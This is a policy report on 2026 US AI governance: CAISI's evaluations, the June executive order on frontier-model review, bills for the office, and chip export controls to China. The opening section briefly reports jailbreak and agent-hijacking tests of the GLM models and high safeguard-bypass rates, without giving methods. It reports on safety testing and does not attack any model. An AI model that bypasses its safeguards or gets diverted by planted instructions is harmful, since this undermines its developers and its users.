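CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert a model from its user's task. GLM-5.2 seemed more robust against both than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. But the tests covered only attacks made through prompts, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards in other ways.

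The problem became more pressing with the next version, GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released on 14 August. CAISI published an assessment of its cyber capabilities on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reported that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in the comparison, but CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capability.

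The government can use reports like these to judge how long an American lead is likely to last, and businesses can use them to learn about the risks of products they might install. The reports come too late to affect the model's release, since in both cases Zhipu had released it about a month before the findings appeared.

### Mythos Preview and the May agreements

Interest in testing American models before release revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues describe it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyber exploits entirely without human help. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long, so it gave the model only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing, to let them repair software before attackers had anything comparable. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical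 software.

Officials had heard predictions of dangerous models for years. Now Anthropic was withholding a model it could have sold, because of a threat that clearly fit the administration's own view of national security. The company confirmed that it was discussing the model with the government.

CAISI was badly placed to take charge of the response. It had appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director that same month, but the White House removed him after four days and Chris Fall replaced him. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

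In May, Fall announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Five of the leading American developers had now agreed to let CAISI test their models. CAISI also disclosed that it had renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directives and the action plan. Axios called the expansion a sharp change from an approach that had put rapid innovation first. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section describing the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

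### The order of 2 June 2026

The White House was meanwhile preparing an executive order. It invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly called it off (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the delay to fears that the order would make American companies less competitive. According to Gizmodo, an earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. Trump signed a nearly identical version of the postponed text on 2 June, with a 30-day limit.

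Section 3 of the order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates two things. The first is a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main electronic intelligence service, uses it to decide which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The second is a voluntary framework for developers. Under it a company can:

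- ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it;
- help choose those partners, who get the model early in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The bar on licensing is broad. Nothing in the section may be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasted this with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The contrast is a little overdrawn, since Biden's order required companies to report on their models but not to obtain a licence.

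The order does not mention CAISI. It gives the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which need only consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST's director. Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that some officials thought a new group was getting a job CAISI already did. One argument for the choice is that the NSA knows far more about real cyberattacks than a standards agency does and can use secret information about them. But an intelligence service is unlikely to publish much, and under the order it would look only at cyber capabilities, while CAISI also tests for biological and chemical dangers.

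Despite the ban on mandatory preclearance, the government directed Anthropic on 12 June to keep all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from using its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for all users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

The Commerce Department formally made this decision, as an export control, but according to Transformer it resulted from a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, and Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic, but neither appears to have had much effect on the government's decision to force the model off the market.

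### The framework that companies could not copy

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but would not disclose its contents or when companies would begin using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the cyber benchmarks and the threshold for covered models but not the framework, and outside observers had expected to read it.

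Most of what is public comes from people briefed on the White House's 4 August meetings with companies. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model must be closed, meaning that its developer keeps the weights, and must combine state-of-the-art capabilities with a risk to national security. The framework doesn't clearly define either of those terms. During the review, the government would limit who could use a model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions.

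The framework excludes open models and states that it does not restrict them after release. This spares open-weight developers a review that would be hard to enforce against copies already in circulation. Under the framework, the government would also have no agreed procedure for examining an American company's open-weight counterpart to GLM-5.3 before release, even though nobody could recall the model afterwards.

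Officials did not let the companies at the August meeting scan or photograph the document. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that some of the companies were working largely from memory a month later, and that the final version had no process for telling the public about incidents involving unreleased models. One source summed up the definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

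The secrecy drew criticism from people who usually disagree. ARI, which wants binding rules, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary than anything Biden had done. His charge is hard to reconcile with the text of the order, which makes participation voluntary. But after the government shut off Anthropic's models in June, a company might well doubt that it was free to refuse. Semafor also reported industry concern that firms left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

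### Money, directors and publications

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as the institute's first budget in 2024, although the office now has more companies to deal with and much more capable models to test. Transformer puts the year's total nearer $15 million, because CAISI also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. Its British counterpart has roughly six to eight times as much, depending on whether one counts the loan.

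Fall resigned in July, three months after his selection, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The office has had no permanent leader since. NIST's director is its acting head while also running the rest of NIST.

In June 2026, shortly after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials responsible, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Gizmodo. Republican Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", in a letter reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Budd based his case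 on competition, writing that CAISI's public reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models and that open findings help other researchers build better tests.

NIST's own list shows that the office either never fully stopped publishing its research or has since resumed, although ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, describes it as having stopped. The GLM-5.2 findings came out less than three weeks after Budd's letter, and the list goes on to include a joint exercise with the British institute, the GLM-5.3 assessment, the practices for incident response and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives someone attempting a task. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The list still contains very little about how individual American models, the ones that the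 agreements cover, perform in the office's tests.

### Two readings of the move towards the White House

On 12 October 2026 the technology news site *The Information* reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the office about six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the office had recently been asked to report informally to a part of the White House.

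Critics fear for the office's independence. Political staff might soften or withhold a finding that embarrassed an important company or complicated a policy, and an informal arrangement leaves few records of who decided what. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts in such roles. The critics' concern has some basis, because Cairncross had already helped stop the office from publishing.

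Others think the change could give the office more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told *The Information* that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown a need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the people who decide AI policy. In June, the government restricted Anthropic's models with little regard for what its own testers had found, which is evidence for this diagnosis.

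Both readings may be right, because the same move could increase the office's influence and reduce its independence. The worry about independence is more serious. Companies and foreign governments can use CAISI's results only if they believe them, and the office has no legal protection if an official pressures it to change a result.

The move also adds to an already crowded set of federal AI bodies, including the Super Intelligence Force that Trump set up in October. Its head, Jay Clayton, is also the administration's AI "czar", responsible for coordinating federal efforts to keep the American lead. The president has also commissioned a report on AI's risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The White House described these steps to the Associated Press but did not answer its specific questions about CAISSI, so it isn't clear whether the force will direct CAISSI, rely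 on its tests or bypass it.

CAISI counts as kept with a changed purpose, rather than kept on paper only, because it has completed dozens of evaluations and signed up three more companies under a president who began by dismissing AI safety. No statute protected it during that time, but the companies wanted it, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give it more money and support. Its work on hacking and weapons was also easy to defend as national security. Those advantages kept the tests going but did not secure a permanent director or a larger appropriation.

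### The bills to write the office into law

A statute would make the office harder to abolish. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The bill would establish the office in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise $20 million a year for the fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

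Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the office needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the office could hire. Transformer attributes the lower figure partly to House rules, which stop a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, then $20 million. The science committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, also favoured more money and promised to work on the number as the bill advanced.

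| Source of money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| Technology Modernization Fund | $10 million over two years | Loan |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Approved in committee, June 2026 |
| Obernolte's amendment to that act | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Discussion draft |

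The committee's bill would mostly secure the office's current work. It would give staff more certainty about their jobs, which might help recruitment. Developers could still decline to take part. The bill also calls for a study of whether the office should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers. Some members of Congress have gone further and discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War Department, according to Transformer's sources. They reason that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in a successful industry's products.

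The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would move the office out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The office would license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could disregard the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws, and it lost most of its Democratic support because of that provision.

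After the committee vote, the narrower bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, told Transformer that nothing might happen for a while, until "some scary thing happens" and Congress suddenly wants to strengthen the office. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere that summer were such a scare, but in November the office's allocation was still $10 million a year.

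## Export controls on AI chips for China

The controls on selling AI chips to China have a statutory basis, which CAISI still lacks. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government decide which American technology may go to which foreign buyers, and the new administration kept using that power. But it repeatedly changed its mind about how strict to be. It barred one Nvidia chip in April 2025 and approved it that August, created a way to sell a much faster one in January 2026, and in November restricted the foreign data centres that rent such chips to Chinese companies.

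### How the controls work

Congress passed the Act as part of the defence law for fiscal year 2019. The Act covers "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and is meant to stop exports that could add significantly to another country's military strength, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The President must control such exports, but Congress named no chip and set no performance limit, leaving those choices to BIS.

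The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence and, separately, how officials should judge the applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse applications by default, which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban, whereas "case-by-case review" has no such default. BIS can therefore open or close the Chinese market to a chip by changing the review policy, without changing the licence requirement.

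Other controls depend on the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to supply them. The first Trump administration relied mostly on this list, adding Huawei and other Chinese companies to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). BIS can also control goods made abroad if they contain enough American content or if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. This matters because Nvidia's most advanced chips are made in Taiwan.

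### How BIS measures a chip

In October 2022 BIS restricted fast chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. That speed matters when thousands of chips train one model together. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then cut the data transfer rate to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the altered chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

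BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange condition and relying on a chip's total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

The basic step in training and running a neural network is a multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. MacTOPS is how many trillion of these steps the chip can perform per second at its theoretical peak. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations, and chipmakers usually advertise the doubled figure. The bit length is the size of the numbers. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different sizes comparable.

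Nvidia advertises 148 trillion operations per second for the H20 on 16-bit numbers, and 989 trillion for the H200:

- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368
- H200: 989 × 16 = 15,824

The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The H200's TPP is more than three times that, so applications to sell it to China faced a presumption of denial. BIS had also created a lower band to catch slower chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 for chips with a performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP is 2,368, about half the main threshold and 32 points below the 2,400 limit. Its chip area is 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 2.9, also below the limit. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under these limits, and announced it for the Chinese market in November 2023, weeks after BIS published them.

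TPP does not account for memory. A chip running a trained model spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch them, often matters more than raw processing power. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's TPP but 83% of its memory bandwidth.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review for China before 2025 | Review for China since January 2026 |
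|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No licence needed | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Presumption of denial | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,912 | 6,000 | Presumption of denial | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

### The H20 decisions of 2025

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. BIS didn't have to change its thresholds, because it can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory or connection speeds, which TPP doesn't measure. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use.

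The administration reversed course within months. In July it assured Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August BIS approved sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 on the condition that the government receive 15% of the proceeds.

Other controls also changed during that year's trade talks. BIS had told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China, then lifted the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms. The Congressional Research Service reported that some former officials objected to this kind of bargaining, pointing out that the United States had refused when China tried to negotiate over security controls in the past.

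Once the H20 was available, China's government raised security concerns about it, and in September the country's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 antitrust approval. China may have been pressing for a better chip, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said he planned to sell the country more advanced chips than the H20.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

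In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the licensing part of this policy into effect on 15 January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) allows case-by-case review of a chip if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,912, is just under the first limit. BIS evidently set the limits to fit existing products. It also restricted the change to chips already on sale in the United States, which makes it harder for Nvidia to design a new chip just under the limits.

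The applicant has to meet a long list of conditions:

- **Supply.** Chinese orders must not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.
- **Volume.** The total TPP of a product sent to China may not exceed half the total that the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States since the product's launch.
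- **Users.** The chips may not go to military, intelligence or weapons users or to companies on the Entity List, and such users may not rent access to them either. The buyer must screen its customers, and the applicant must give BIS a list of remote users connected with China, Russia, Iran and several other places.
- **Models.** A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone that the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
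- **Testing.** An independent laboratory based in the United States must check a sample from each shipment there, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states.

The volume cap is looser than it sounds because it rises with American sales. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China. The conditions on users are strict but hard to check, because BIS would depend largely on what a Chinese buyer tells an American seller about the buyer's customers. The Congressional Research Service noted that BIS has had trouble even inspecting licensed users in China.

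BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they don't face a presumption of denial. Companies seem to have shipped far fewer chips than the rule allows. On the day BIS posted the rule, White House adviser David Sacks was already saying that China was rejecting the H200, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), by December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the previous quarter.

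BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips of the B200's class from January 2025 through December 2026. The January rule also kept it for H200s shipped to China from any country other than the United States, and for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. BIS issued further guidance on those sales in May 2026.

### Whether the government may charge for a licence

The 2018 Act plainly prohibits the government from charging a fee "in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of an export licence application. The Constitution also forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state. The 15% share of H20 sales faced objections on both grounds.

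The administration used a less direct method for the H200. The chips come from Taiwan, and the January rule requires a laboratory to test them in the United States, so they must enter the country before going to China. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on this class of chips under the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. He exempted chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products and most other domestic uses. The law firm Baker McKenzie concluded that the easier licensing appeared to depend on importers first paying the tariff.

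The Congressional Research Service found that each part of this arrangement could be challenged. A tariff that exempts nearly all domestic uses hardly reduces imports, so it may not count as adjusting them. The fee ban might also apply, because the words "in connection with" could cover a charge made under a different law. No court has interpreted that part of the Act. On the constitutional question, the Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and on insurance for export cargoes because they burdened exports directly, though neither fell on the goods themselves, but it has allowed general taxes that exporters pay along with everyone else.

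The government has some grounds for defending the charge as an import tariff. It collects the money on import, the tariff might fall on some chips that stay in the country, and a company that made its chips in the United States and exported them would pay nothing. It would be harder to defend the charge as a fee for a service, such as reviewing an application, because the amount depends on the value of the chips.

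A court may never rule on these arguments. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue, because if they won, the government could refuse the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked to see company records, not to cancel the arrangement. The fee ban is the closest thing in the Act to a statutory mandate on this subject, and so far it has changed how the government collects the money but has not stopped it from doing so.

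### The suspended rule on subsidiaries

A company on the Entity List can buy through a subsidiary that is not on it. In September 2025 BIS tried to stop this with a rule extending the restrictions to affiliates at least 50% owned by listed companies. That November, during a truce in the trade dispute with China, it suspended the rule for a year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the suspension, which was due to end on 9 November 2026, to 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). On the same day as the BIS extension, China extended the suspension of its own restrictions on 16 American entities for two months, and its commerce ministry linked the decision to the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The matching periods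 suggest that each government is holding its measure in reserve for the negotiations.

The Trump administration issued the subsidiaries rule itself, so the rule isn't one of the measures that had to survive the reversals. It is still a clear example of a control that remains in the regulations but isn't being applied. BIS wrote it under the 2018 Act on national security grounds and applied it for only a few weeks.

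### Megaspeed and the Nvidia controversy

Licensing decisions matter less if chips reach China without a licence. That possibility became a scandal in November 2026, when the *New York Times* published an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Huang resigned around the same time, after reports of a relationship with a person suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. He disputes that the person is a Chinese agent, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later.

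Megaspeed's history shows how a buyer can satisfy the rules on paper. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, retraces that history from the newspaper's reporting. In October 2023 BIS blocked sales to companies based in China wherever they operated. Three weeks later Megaspeed's ownership passed to a newly registered Singapore company, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers or experience running data centres, and it finished the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions in financing and bought chips without needing a licence because it was registered in Singapore.

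Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. One may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Nobody needs a licence to sell chips to Aivres, McGuire explains, because the export controls do not stop sales to Chinese companies inside the United States.

Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, and said he had probably become aware of the possibility around 2025. He also said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not be held accountable for his customers' sales. Senators asked repeatedly how many chips Megaspeed had received, but he gave no clear answer, which makes it hard to estimate how much computing power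 China gained. McGuire considers the affair at least a "massive compliance failure" by Nvidia, though investigators have not yet established whether the company knew who was behind Megaspeed.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies could lawfully use chips they were not allowed to buy by renting computing time from data centres in Malaysia or Singapore, because they never took possession of the hardware. BIS restricted this on 19 November 2026, with a rule it had released a few days after Huang's resignation. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

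The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips when the seller knows that they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H200s (12,000,000 / 15,824) or 333 B200s, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. BIS adds up data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading the work across them.

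BIS built the rule around the movement and use of chips because the 2018 Act covers exports, re-exports and transfers of goods within a foreign country, and renting out a computer is not ordinarily any of these. If a data centre begins to serve Chinese customers on this scale after receiving its chips, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements significant but contestable.

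The rule has two large exceptions. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what users see on shopping sites and social media, on the ground that they don't pose the same threat. BIS will also judge license applications case by case. McGuire describes the rule as prohibiting China from renting large quantities of chips it can't buy, but BIS could still license such rentals, and it hasn't published enough about its intentions to show how often it will.

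BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. Another provision makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to order advanced chips from foreign factories through companies in third countries. The same document formally ended the Biden administration's plan for worldwide licensing.

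According to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. This is odd because BIS has the legal powers and technical staff for export controls. The Treasury had also played a leading role in the order on testing frontier models, which largely bypassed CAISI.

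### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress may soon decide some of these questions itself. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to this.

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it includes language on Chinese companies' remote use of overseas data centres.
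- **The Chip Security Act** would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from suppliers such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators softened the part on servicing, so that suppliers would need American permission instead of facing an outright ban.

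The Overwatch Act would make part of the chip controls mandatory by statute. BIS could no longer approve a B200 for China by amending its review policy, as it did for the H200. Congress's power to block other licences may be weaker in practice, because a resolution with legal force would presumably need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. An earlier proposal, H.R. 6875, would have gone further by requiring Congress to pass a law approving each licence.

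The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would extend the 2018 Act to remote access, so BIS could regulate it without treating a data centre's change of customers as a transfer of chips.

A year earlier Nvidia, with the White House's support, successfully lobbied to remove a related measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to China. BIS then put a similar supply condition into its January rule, where officials can change it at will. At the December hearing Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who champions the Overwatch Act, accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to oppose his earlier bill, which Huang now supported. Nvidia had meanwhile announced that cloud customers outside the United States would have to install its chip-tracking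 software.

The provisions were not yet law on 5 December, and the final text of the defence bill was still pending. Their prospects were good. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and Darrell West of Brookings argued in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in it because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, was more cautious, putting the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%.

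### The arguments for selling and for denying

Supporters of sales argue that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep building on American technology, while those who can't will buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. They also argue that the revenue helps Nvidia and AMD stay ahead. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a BIS press release that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

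This argument assumes that China will remain a willing customer, and there is good reason to doubt that. The Chinese government set out to build a complete domestic chip industry in 2014, well before the American controls. It has restricted foreign companies' access to its market as its own companies caught up, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 soon after Washington approved its sale. If Chinese companies buy American chips only until domestic ones are good enough, the sales fill a gap in China's supply without creating lasting dependence.

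Opponents of sales argue that China still struggles to make enough advanced chips, and that computing power limits how many frontier models its companies can train and how widely they can run them. BIS itself warned in the November rule that such models could help with weapons development, spying and cyberattacks. McGuire favours tighter controls to preserve the American lead.

The evidence on what the controls have achieved is mixed. DeepSeek built a strong model on chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits, and BIS concluded in May 2025 that Huawei had developed its Ascend AI chips in violation of American controls. CAISI found that the best Chinese open-weight model of mid-2026 was about six months behind a comparable American one, but the controls may have kept that gap from closing or made little difference to it. Megaspeed also complicates the comparison, because China's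 results partly reflect chips that the controls were supposed to keep out.

On balance, the case for denying China the most powerful chips looks stronger, mainly because China's own policy undercuts the argument that selling them would keep it dependent on US technology. But enforcement matters as much as strict rules, since a presumption of denial did not stop a company with $5.7 million in the bank from acquiring billions of dollars' worth of chips.

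### Separate grades for the framework and its strictness

The framework of the chip controls has survived. The Bureau of Industry and Security still issues rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, measures chips by total processing performance, and requires licences to limit China's military and AI capabilities. The law firm Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards broader controls since October 2022, though it has advanced "in fits and starts".

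BIS kept the presumption of denial for Blackwell-class chips, but for H200-class chips it replaced that presumption with case-by-case review, a volume cap and a 25% tariff. Few H200-class chips are now going to China, more because of Beijing and Nvidia than because of BIS. BIS is now stricter on rented computing power than it was when Trump took office, at least until it begins to rule on the licence applications.

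## The AI diffusion rule

BIS released the AI diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office, under the same 2018 Act as its earlier chip controls, which covered China and a limited number of other countries. The diffusion rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with easier or harder terms depending on the buyer. Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

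### Three groups of countries

The rule's terms depended on the chips' destination and on where the buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters, so a Chinese company's data centre in France would have counted as Chinese. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the middle group at about 120 countries.

| Group | Examples | Terms for advanced chips |
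|---|---|---|
| 18 favoured partners | Britain, Japan, Germany, Taiwan | No individual licence, if the buyer signed a certificate |
| Middle group | India, Poland, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates | Licences likely up to a national cap, then refused |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | Presumption of denial |

The cap for a middle-group country, in the text issued by BIS (2025), was a total processing performance (TPP) of 790,000,000 for the years 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100 has the same TPP as the H200, 15,824, so the cap in H100s was:

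790,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 49,900

Chips that a country had imported before 2025 did not count toward its cap. Newer chips would have used up the cap faster, since the same total covered only about 21,900 of Nvidia's B200s. The United States could have raised a country's cap by up to 100% if that country's government gave suitable assurances.

A country could have imported far more than its cap, because small orders and chips for approved data centre operators did not count towards it. A buyer could receive a TPP of 26,900,000 a year without a licence, enough for a university or a medium-sized company. Large operators could apply for one of two kinds of approval.

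A company from the United States or a favoured country could seek a "universal" approval covering sites around the world. It could then keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside those countries, and no more than 7% in any single country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Other companies, except those from embargoed countries, could seek a "national" approval for one country at a time. Each of these came with its own limit, which rose every quarter:

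| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders, per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Middle-group country, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| The same country with full government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| One nationally approved operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| The same operator in 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

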